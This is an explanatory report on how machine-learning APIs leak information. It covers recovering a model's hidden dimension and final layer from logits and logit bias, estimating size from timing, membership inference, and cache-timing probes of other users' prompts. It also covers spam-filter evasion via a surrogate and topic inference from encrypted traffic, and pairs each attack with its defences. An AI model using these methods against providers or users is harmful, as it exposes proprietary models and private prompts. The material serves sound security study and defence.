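
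### Safer logs

Moving details from error messages to the log helps only if the log is private. The team should try to open it from an account with no special rights, and also request it directly from the server, because a page can look private when the data behind it is not, as Hugging Face's hidden button shows. Since March 2026, paying Hugging Face customers have been able to make a demo "protected", which, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Changelog*, hides its source code while the app stays public. The team should still check separately who can read the log.

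Even a private log should contain as little as possible, since employees, suppliers and anyone who breaks in may read it. It's best to remove a secret before the program writes it to the log, because logs are quickly copied to backups and monitoring services. GitHub's build system does this by replacing every registered secret with a placeholder. A team can add a similar filter to its own logging code, but the filter will miss a key that the program has shortened or encoded, so it's still worth deleting the lines of code that print settings.

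The log can usually record the length, time and request number of a customer's question instead of its text. If engineers need real questions to investigate a fault, they can turn on full logging for a short period and delete those logs afterwards. The team should also keep access tokens out of web addresses, or set the web server to drop everything after the question mark in an address before it logs a request.

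### Testing every reply

Ordinary tests check that good requests work, so they seldom trigger the errors that leak information. A team should also send requests that are wrong in as many ways as it can think of:

- an empty message and one far over the limit
- a damaged image, and a text file with an image's name
- text where the program expects a number
- a request for a model that doesn't exist

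Each of these should go through every route the service offers, including streamed answers and live audio, because routes may report errors differently. A short script can then search the replies for file paths, version numbers, memory addresses and the word "Traceback". To test for leaked secrets, the team can give a test copy of the service a made-up key and search both the replies and the log for it. The team should repeat the tests whenever it updates the serving software, because some of the vLLM routes that still leaked in June had been added shortly before the first fix or after it.

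## What can be worked out from the scores and probabilities an API returns?

A service that is working as intended may return a number with its answer, such as a spam score or the probability of each word. Customers often want these numbers so that they can set their own thresholds or spot doubtful answers. An outsider can collect thousands of these numbers and use them to infer details of the model or its training data.

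### A copy of a spam filter

Pearce and Landers published the code behind the surrogate of Proofpoint's email filter in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). The surrogate learned from the scores in message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Senders can't usually read an email's headers after it reaches someone else's inbox, but some of Proofpoint's customers were sending them back. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could score the email and pass it to the customer's own mail server, which then returned it to the sender with the score attached.

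Each returned email gives an attacker one text and its score. With enough of these, the attacker can train the surrogate and try thousands of words on it without sending any email. According to AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), the filter scored every word on several variables and marked an email as spam if the total was too low. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* lists "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" among the words that scored well, and "software", "99" and "unsub" among those that scored badly. Few attackers would have thought of adding "tyson" without the surrogate, though anyone might guess that "unsub" looks like spam.

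Proofpoint replied that the problem was limited. It said the engine was one of several and detected only spam, not viruses or other malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would not match it. The score in the headers was an intermediate one that did not directly decide whether to block an email, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. MITRE's record of the flaw rates its severity at 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low.

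The scores can still help an attacker, though these are fair points about the likely damage. An intermediate score can show whether a change helped, and a word that the model associates with legitimate email may keep that association through many rule updates. Neither the reply nor MITRE's record gives a success rate against the whole product, so it is hard to tell how much the other engines would have caught. Proofpoint also told customers that they could turn the header off without making the filter less effective, so those who never looked at the scores had been taking a small risk with no benefit.

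### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

A spam score is a single number, but a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and together these logits contain information about the model's design.

The last step of the calculation is a multiplication. By then the model has turned the prompt into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token, to get the list of logits z:

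z = W h

The hidden dimension is much smaller than the vocabulary. The first Llama models had 32,000 tokens but hidden dimensions of only 4,096 to 8,192, so a few thousand numbers determined all 32,000 logits.

The table shows each token's row of W and its logits for three prompts in a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, h = (3, −1) |
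|---|---|---|---|---|
| rate | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| loan | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| house | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bank | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| fee | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The first logit for "house", for example, is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. An outsider who can see the logits, but not W or the hidden vectors, can find that the third logit in every line is twice the first minus the second. For "bank", that is 2 × 4 − 7 = 1. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, with different multipliers. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the same as the hidden dimension, d. The rank cannot exceed d, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals d.

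Returning log-probabilities instead of logits hides very little. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every possible next token after a given prompt. An outsider can cancel that number by subtracting one fixed token's log-probability from each of the others, which leaves the differences between their logits.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into an attack on commercial models. Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and gives the size of each. The first d components are large and the rest are tiny, so the attacker can find d by looking for the drop in size. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop became visible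 after slightly more than 2,048 prompts.

The method was off by at most 1 for five of the six open models tested. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it gave 757 instead of 768. The researchers inspected that model and found that it used only 757 independent directions at normal precision.

The same decomposition also gives an attacker W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix. In the toy case, doubling every number in W and halving every number in h produces exactly the same logits, so the attacker can't tell from the logits which version the model contains.

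### Rebuilding logits that the API does not return

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered a *logit bias*, a setting that lets customers add a number of their choice to a token's logit to steer the model towards or away from certain words.

With a large bias B, an attacker can push any four tokens into the top five, next to the token R that would have come first anyway. If y_i is the log-probability returned for token i, then:

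z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The attacker rebuilds the whole list of logits for one prompt by working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, then repeats this for more than d prompts, where d is the model's hidden dimension. To find only d, the attacker needs logits for slightly more than d tokens per prompt instead of the whole vocabulary.

Returning fewer values would not have stopped the attack. Carlini and colleagues also worked out a method for a much stricter API, which returns only the top token's log-probability and allows a bias of −1 or nothing. A bias of −1 on token t multiplies that token's share of the softmax sum by 1/e, or about 0.37. If the token had probability p, the sum shrinks from 1 to 1 + (1/e − 1)p, and the probabilities of all the other tokens rise to fill the gap. With y for the top token's log-probability before the bias and y′ for its value afterwards:

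y − y′ = log(1 + (1/e − 1)p)

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Suppose the top token's log-probability rises from −0.5000 to −0.4347. The difference y − y′ is −0.0653, and exp(−0.0653) − 1 is about −0.0632. So p = −0.0632 / −0.6321 = 0.10. The attacker knows that token t had a probability of 10%, although the API did not return that probability.

This method was less precise than the first, recovering about 6 bits of each logit compared with 23, and took four times as many requests. Attackers could also recover logits when the API hid log-probabilities, as long as users could set a bias. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this attack took 3.7 requests per logit and recovered 18 bits of each.

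### What the attack cost, and what changed

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five of its models and confirmed that the dimensions they found were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
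| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. To protect the weights, the researchers copied the last layer of only ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

The last layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers before it. But the hidden dimension is a rough guide to a model's total size. The logits of ada and babbage also revealed which of two common methods the models used to normalise their hidden vectors, because one reduces the rank by one in a variant of the test. None of this would let a competitor run the model, but it was exact information about weights the company had never released.

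Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and published it at about the same time, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Because two groups found it at nearly the same time, keeping it secret would probably not have protected anyone for long.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed an API feature that returned log-probabilities for the tokens in the user's prompt. That feature would have let an attacker collect many lists of logits with one request.

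### NightVision: one number at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need the bias setting. Its attack, NightVision, uses only the log-probability of the token the model picked and the server's response time.

Without a bias, the attacker has to wait for a token to come up by chance. The rank calculation also needs the same tokens for every prompt. If the toy model never picks "bank" in answer to the third prompt, the table has a gap, and the attacker has to drop that line. The other four lines still show the pattern. In general, the attacker needs a *common set* of more than d tokens that have each come up at least once for every prompt used.

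Ordinary prompts don't work for this, because the model keeps picking the same few words. Ellis and colleagues used strings of five random characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, which almost anything might follow. They also set the *temperature*, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, to 2, the highest value that most APIs allow. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens had 14% of the total probability, compared with 34% for a more ordinary prompt at the same temperature. A search program improved the prompts by changing one character at a time.

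The researchers took 20,000 prompts and sampled each up to a million times. They then repeatedly deleted the prompt or token with the most gaps until no gaps remained. The components of the resulting matrix shrink gradually instead of dropping sharply after d, so another program locates the bend in the curve and rounds the answer up to a multiple of 128.

#### From response time to depth and size

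The second stage estimates the number of layers, L. The attacker sends long inputs and asks for a single token, so that the server spends nearly all its time reading. In each layer, the model compares the tokens of the input with one another, and the work grows with the square of the input's length ℓ. For long inputs, the response time T is roughly:

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

The attacker times open models whose layer count L and hidden dimension d are known to find the constants α and β, then times the target at several lengths ℓ and solves for L. If the target has the same hidden dimension as a 32-layer reference model but its response time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ², it probably has about 48 layers.

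A standard formula then gives the total number of parameters. With typical proportions for the layers and a vocabulary of V tokens, it comes to about:

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters. Its proportions came from a model of the same family, so it fits models from other families less well.

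#### How accurate it is

Estimates of the hidden dimension were off by an average of 23% across 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. They were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, possibly because even a million samples per prompt were too few.

For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for depth and total size, assuming the attacker already had an accurate hidden dimension. When Ellis and colleagues used NightVision's own estimates throughout, on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the errors averaged about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for size. With a 65% error, the estimate for a 100-billion-parameter model could be as low as 35 billion or as high as 165 billion. For models with fewer than 3 billion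 parameters, the errors in depth and size were often over 100%.

The researchers ran all 32 models themselves, one at a time on a known type of chip. Switching between two Nvidia chips made little difference. But a commercial server handles many customers at once and may spread one model over many chips, so its response times are likely to be harder to interpret. An attacker who only wants a rough estimate of a model's size may do better to test how many obscure facts it can recall.

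#### What it would cost

For models with billions of parameters, NightVision needed more than 200 billion tokens, with a median of about 400 billion and about 800 billion in the longest runs. The timing stage uses only 10 million of these. Almost all the rest are input tokens, which providers usually charge less for than output tokens.

| Price per million tokens | 200 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens | 800 billion tokens |
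|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $1 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| $5 | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |

API prices vary widely, and the largest models, whose size most interests competitors, tend to be expensive. Time is another obstacle. The longest runs made 20 billion requests of about 40 tokens each. At that length, 200 billion tokens would take about 5 billion requests, or 58 days at a thousand requests a second.

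NightVision used between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the stricter of the 2024 methods to get within 30% of the hidden dimension, with a median of about 50 times. Removing the bias setting didn't close the leak, but it made the attack much more expensive and less accurate, and few people would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for an estimate that might be off by half.

Some providers also restrict their APIs more than NightVision assumes. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists what the main APIs return. GPT-5 and Claude return no probabilities, so NightVision's first stage would not work on them. The same list gives up to 5 values per token for Microsoft's Azure service and up to 20 for GPT-4 and Gemini, whereas Ellis and colleagues describe most commercial APIs as returning only one. NightVision would need fewer requests with an API that returns 20, since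 each request would fill in 20 entries of the table instead of one.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Probabilities also contain information about the training data. Training raises the probability a model gives to the texts it learns from, so an unusually high probability for a text suggests that the model was trained on it. Most membership inference relies on this.

Suppose an attacker has two letters of complaint and a reference model that was not trained on the bank's data, and wants to know whether the bank trained its chatbot on the letters. The table gives invented values for the average log-probability per token. Values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

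| | Bank's model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Letter B | −2.0 | −3.5 | 1.5 |

Letter B is more likely to come from the training data, because it is an unusual text to which the bank's model assigns a much higher probability than expected. The bank's model gives Letter A a higher probability still, but the reference model rates that letter almost as probable, perhaps because it consists of stock phrases. Researchers call this correction using a reference model *calibration*. A version that needs less computation replaces the reference model with an ordinary compression program and measures how much the program can shrink the text.

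To test whether a text was in the training data, an attacker needs the probabilities the model assigns to that text. OpenAI's API once returned these for the user's own prompt, which would have been ideal. If an API returns only the 20 highest probabilities for the next word, the attacker can still submit the text up to a certain word and check whether the word that follows is on the list. Short texts are hard to test either way, because texts inside and outside the training data often share phrases.

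### Why a low membership risk does not rule out copying

Liu and colleagues show that a team can't conclude that its model won't repeat its training data just because a membership inference test finds almost no signal. This is because membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, while copying depends on how high that probability is.

Two invented cases show the difference between detecting that a text was in the training data and getting the model to reproduce it. Training on a famous passage might raise the chance that a model completes it correctly from 90% to 95%. That increase is only weak evidence of membership, even though the model usually reproduces the passage. For a customer's unusual sentence, training might raise the chance from one in a trillion to one in 100 million. A good membership test could detect this 10,000-fold increase, but the model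 would almost never write the sentence.

Differential privacy has the same limitation because it bounds how much one record can change the model. Liu and colleagues tested it on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. Differential privacy reduced copying, but stricter settings brought little further reduction, particularly for passages of ten tokens.

One proposal is to measure the risk of copying by the number of attempts it takes. An API is *(l, b)-inextractable* if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts on average to get any protected passage of l tokens. A passage can come out at the first attempt if b is 0, while b = 32 means the attacker needs more than 4 billion attempts on average.

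To estimate b, the team runs a protected text through the model and notes where each correct token comes in the model's list of candidates. Many APIs let users restrict the choice to the top k tokens and raise the temperature, which makes those k almost equally likely. If the correct token is in place r, the best an attacker can do is therefore a chance of 1/r. Suppose the five tokens of a passage are in places 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4:

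p ≤ 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/8 = 2^−3

So b is 3, and the attacker needs at least eight attempts on average. The team repeats this for every passage and takes the lowest b. Each text needs only one pass through the model, which is much faster than generating thousands of answers and searching them for copies.

The researchers applied the measure to Llama 3.1 8B, with passages from a collection of books as the protected text. About 20% of the passages were extractable at b = 32. Instruction tuning followed by training against word-for-word copying reduced this to 0.4%, and limiting the probabilities the API returned reduced it to 0.03%.

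These figures are worst cases because they assume an attacker who knows the text before each passage and the best settings for every token. No real attacker would know all of this. The last reduction also depends on the method's assumption that attackers can tune the settings only for tokens whose probabilities they see. A low b is therefore a reason to look at a passage more closely, but it doesn't show that someone could easily extract the passage. It also doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data, because some texts from outside the training data were easy to extract too.

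### How to limit the numbers

The simplest remedy is to return only the answer, but some customers have good uses for the numbers. The alternatives each stop different attacks.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return only labels or text | Rank attacks, membership tests that use probabilities, copying a filter from its scores | Training a copy on the answers, and searching for changes that flip a label |
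| Round the numbers | Attacks that rely on very small shifts | Larger shifts, and changes that cross a rounding boundary |
| Return fewer values | Collecting logits quickly | NightVision, which needs one value per request |
| Remove the logit bias | The 2024 attacks | NightVision, at a much higher cost |
| Give detail by role | Collection by strangers | Stolen accounts, dishonest customers, and scores that travel on with a message |
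| Limit the number of requests | Attacks that need millions of requests | Tests of a single record, and attackers with many accounts |

Rounding works better against some attacks than others. If an API rounded log-probabilities to two decimals, the shift of 0.0653 in the earlier example would appear as 0.06 or 0.07, and the attacker would estimate the token's probability at between 9% and 11%. A token with a probability of 0.1% causes a shift of only 0.0006, which rounding would usually hide. Rounding is much less effective against the method that uses large biases, because a large bias raises even a rare token's log-probability enough to read easily. Carlini and colleagues expect that adding enough random noise would stop their attack, but it would also make the numbers less useful to customers.

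The researchers also suggest replacing the logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not use, which would still serve many customers. This is safe only if the API doesn't return log-probabilities in the same request. Banning a token with probability p raises the top token's log-probability by −log(1 − p), which is 0.105 for a token with a 10% chance. This shift reveals p even more clearly than a bias of −1 does. Calculating the log-probabilities before applying the ban doesn't help, since the attacker can ban the top token, read the value of the next one, and continue down the list. The API should refuse requests that combine banned tokens with log-probabilities. The researchers suggest the same rule for the logit bias and estimate that it would make their attack ten times as expensive.

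Request limits are most useful against the attacks that need the most data. A provider would probably notice 5 billion requests made of random symbols, even if they were spread across many accounts, as requests were in the campaigns against Claude. A limit on biased requests for each prompt is harder to set, because it must be low enough to keep attackers from collecting d logits, but a limit based on d would reveal its approximate value. The provider would also have to count requests across all users, which means keeping records of what they asked. A membership test on one letter may take only a few requests, so no practical limit would prevent it.

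A provider that mainly wants to conceal its model's hidden dimension can disguise it instead. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of a small GPT-2 model and fed them random numbers too small to affect its answers noticeably. The model's hidden dimension was 768 but appeared to be 1,024. This protects only the hidden dimension, and the provider has to keep the disguise secret.

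The choice depends on who uses the numbers. The bank's mortgage customers have no use for log-probabilities, so the chatbot should not return any. The bank's fraud department may need exact scores from its own models, but the bank can show these on an internal page and remove them from anything it sends outside. A business customer who needs to know which answers are doubtful can often manage with "high", "medium" and "low". None of these measures changes how long the server takes to respond, so an attacker who learns the hidden dimension in some other way could still use NightVision's timing stage.

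## What do timing, token counts and other response metadata reveal?

Even an API that returns no scores reveals more than its answer. Most responses include *metadata*, such as the model's name and the number of tokens used. Response times and the sizes of network packets also carry information. Signals like these, which come from how a system responds rather than from the content of its answer, are called *side channels*. NightVision used response times to estimate a model's size, but side channels can also reveal what other people asked. Any customer can observe some side channels, while others require access to network traffic or logs.

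### The fields of a response

Suppose the bank moves its chatbot to a newer base model that writes hidden *reasoning*, a kind of working notes, before each answer. It also lets outside mortgage brokers query the chatbot through an API. A broker sends a question of 40 tokens, and the answer comes with this invented metadata:

```
{
  "model": "openbase-8b-v3-lending",
  "system_fingerprint": "fp_4c19a7",
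  "service_tier": "standard",
  "finish_reason": "length",
  "usage": {
    "prompt_tokens": 460,
    "cached_tokens": 416,
    "completion_tokens": 400,
    "reasoning_tokens": 310
  }
}
```

Any customer can read these fields.

| Field | What the broker learns | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| model | The base model and its version | The model |
| system_fingerprint | A label for the server's current set-up. When it changes, the bank has probably changed its software or its model | The operator |
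| service_tier | The class of service that handled the request, such as standard or priority | The operator |
| finish_reason | The answer hit a length limit, which the token count puts at 400 | The operator |
| prompt_tokens | 460 − 40 = 420 tokens of hidden instructions and formatting | The operator |
| cached_tokens | The server had recently processed the first 416 tokens of this prompt | The operator, and sometimes other users |
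| reasoning_tokens | The model wrote 310 tokens of hidden reasoning and only 90 of visible answer | The model |

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) contains much the same list. Song designed a way for a provider to prove that it ran the model it advertised without revealing the weights, the hidden prompts or the hidden reasoning. To define what such a proof may show, Song had to list what customers can already see, including the length of the hidden reasoning, which the usage counts reveal. A competitor could send the same hundred problems every week and notice from the counts when a provider shortens the reasoning to save money.

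Token counts can also link one service to another. Suppose three texts come to 57, 31 and 112 tokens on one service, and to 477, 451 and 532 on another. The difference is always 420, so the two services probably use the same tokenizer, and the second adds 420 more hidden tokens than the first. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Bo Chen, 2026) scored pairs of models by the share of 30 texts that showed the most common difference. On 12 pairs, a cut-off of 0.725 separated related models from unrelated ones without error. On 12 new pairs, only 6 gave enough data, partly because Google's Gemini models left out the counts, and the same cut-off missed 2 of the 4 related pairs. A constant difference is therefore good evidence of a shared tokenizer, but a varying one doesn't rule out a shared model family.

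Honest customers use the same signals to check what they are buying. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared 24 offers of well-known models from unofficial resellers with the official versions, using two sets of questions. In over a third of the comparisons, the reseller's response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's, which could mean that the seller was secretly switching models. Removing the metadata also makes it harder for customers to check a bill or notice that an answer was cut short. The bank could keep the finish reason, replace the model's name with a product name, and charge brokers by the question so that it doesn't have to report tokens.

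### How a fast reply reveals someone else's prompt

The cached_tokens field exists because servers use *prompt caching* to avoid repeating computation on long prompts. For each token, a chat model computes intermediate results that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a later prompt opens with the same text, the server can reuse the stored results for that shared *prefix*. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, this cuts the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%.

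Customers can measure the shorter wait. If the bank keeps one cache for all its brokers, a broker who suspects that a rival has submitted a particular property report can send the opening of the same report. If the first token comes back unusually fast, somebody has probably sent that text recently. The match must be exact and often long. Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, the documentation for its cloud service, gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens. Storing entries for longer saves more money but gives an attacker more time. Microsoft's page lists 24 hours as the default for newer models, while OpenAI's *API Prompt Caching*, an older announcement, promised to clear unused entries within an hour.

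#### The 2025 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. One account played the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in some tests. Another played the attacker and sent a prompt with the same first 95%. In random order, the researchers timed 250 of these attacker prompts, which were likely to hit the cache, and 250 new random prompts, which had to miss it.

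They compared the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(t) is the share of replies that have arrived by time t, the test looks for the largest gap in favour of the hits:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

If 70% of the likely hits but only 20% of the misses arrive within 0.4 seconds, D is at least 0.5. With 250 timings of each kind, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about exp(−250 D²). The researchers reported caching only if this probability was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a D above about 0.27.

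Tests detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of those eight (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), a customer's request could hit a cache entry created by a customer in another organisation. At OpenAI, this happened with text-embedding-3-small, an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers for use in search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said.

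That result also revealed part of the embedding model's design. A server can reuse stored results for a shared prefix only if each token's results depend on no later tokens, as in a *decoder-only* model. In an encoder, every token's results depend on the whole text, so changing the end of a prompt makes all the stored results useless. Gu and colleagues got cache hits on prompts with different endings, and the returned embeddings changed with the ending, so the server was not repeating a stored answer. They concluded that the model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had never disclosed. A test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44. More than half of the APIs also reported the server's processing time, often in undocumented fields, which let the researchers avoid network noise.

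The audit did not produce a practical way to read strangers' prompts. An attacker would have to guess the text token by token, and one wrong guess would ruin the rest. Repeating a measurement doesn't help, because the attacker's own first attempt puts the guess in the cache. An attacker could more realistically confirm a text they already have or fill in a blank in a known form.

At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the audit was published.

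#### Why the leak came back through a gateway

Separate caches protect customers only if the provider can tell one customer from another. The gateway OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, by default under its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept different customers' caches separate when customers called them directly, but that through OpenRouter one customer could get cache hits on another's entries at all three.

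At Groq, response times alone were not conclusive, but the cached_tokens field showed a cache hit in every reply that reported a count. Fireworks did not report the field in this test, but its timings clearly showed the sharing. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests hit another customer's cache entry. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own keys for each provider, though they then lose some of the convenience and pricing of a gateway. The bank would create the same problem if it sent all its brokers' requests to a supplier under one account.

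#### Hiding a hit is harder than it looks

Delaying each hit in a shared cache until it looks like a miss does not hide the hit, as Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go*. Customers lose the speed, but the provider still saves computing power, which affects the timing of other requests. Serving software works through its queue in steps and starts each step as soon as the last one ends, so when a hit removes work from the queue, every request behind it finishes earlier. In one test, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore send small requests around the one containing the suspected text and time those instead.

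On a server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt was nearly always enough for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays added to every response would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to reduce the attacker's advantage to a tenth of its maximum. *Mirage* (2026) proposes slowing only suspicious requests. It would slow them to about the speed of the slowest 3% of misses, because smaller delays left differences an attacker could still measure. It is unclear whether this would stop Sun and Xiao's attack, in which the attacker times requests that don't contain the suspected text.

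Giving each customer a separate cache is simpler and more reliable. vLLM supports this with a *salt*, a value that the server mixes into the label of each cache entry so that only requests with the same salt can match it. Separate caches reduce reuse, but the extra work for the bank is small, since its server would process the 420 hidden tokens once for each active broker instead of once for all of them. Separate caches would not have hidden the embedding model's architecture, which a customer can test from a single account. The provider would have to give up caching or the speed it adds to hide that.

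### What a network observer can tell from encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, which means they send each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but hardly changes their length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size of each packet and the time between packets. This leak mainly exposes the user, who can do little about it.

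McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether such an observer could recognise a topic. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings 100 times each, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, and held back 20 of the 100 wordings for the final test, so the classifiers had to recognise the topic in wordings they had not seen.

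They scored each attack by its *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the classifier's precision over all levels of recall. *Recall* is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier catches. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the researchers put random guessing at 50%. The best attack scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models in their results table, although they write 17 in the text. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing.

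#### One conversation in 10,000

Few real conversations are about money laundering, so even a low rate of false alarms could swamp an observer. McDonald and Bar Or therefore calculated the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations to each relevant one. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags:

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

For 17 models, precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning the observer would find one in five of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

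These figures are less certain than they seem, because nobody tested the attack on traffic with that mix. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, in which case "100%" means that none of them set off a false alarm. One false alarm would have cut the precision at 20% recall to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, a real attacker might do better, because the attack improved with more training data and an attacker could watch the same person over many conversations.

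#### Padding, batching and fake packets

The researchers tried three defences. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | AUPRC before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece (padding) | 97.5% → 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Send five tokens at a time (batching) | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts, after a short wait |
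| Insert fake packets at random times | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, and adding fake packets cut the packet-size attack's score on Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%. But batching alone is not reliable. The attack still scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time.

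A score of 92.9% is less of a threat to the user when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the Azure version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, but the projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. This is consistent with what Microsoft says in its announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), that padding on Azure has reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and a better classifier could change the result.

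OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft all added protection between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft pad each piece of text with random characters in a field called "obfuscation". OpenAI's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* says the padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth on networks they trust. The padding covers only the connection between OpenAI and its customer. If the bank used such a service and streamed the text on to its own users, it would have to pad that connection too. It could also turn off streaming, but then users would wait for the whole answer.

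Encrypted traffic can also reveal which model the operator uses. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the kind of request, out of six, 76.7% of the time. For groups of AI agents working together, it identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The observer in these tests had labelled examples and knew all the possible answers, so recognising an unfamiliar model on a busy commercial service would be harder.

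### What a router's choice reveals

To save money, some services use a *router*, a program that sends each request to either a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one based on what the request says. Companies often turn off prompt logging to protect employees' privacy but still record which model answered. Because the router's choice depends on the prompt, the record reveals a little about the prompt's topic. This exposes the user, mainly to the administrators, security staff and accountants who can see the record.

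Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured how a router's choice of model varies with a request's topic, using 1.7 million real requests from two public chat collections. Chen set the open router RouteLLM to send half of all ordinary requests to the strong model, then compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length. Requests involving harassment or self-harm reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often. Sexual requests reached it 10 points more often, but another router sent them to the weak model more often, so an observer has to know which router is in use to infer the topic from the model choice.

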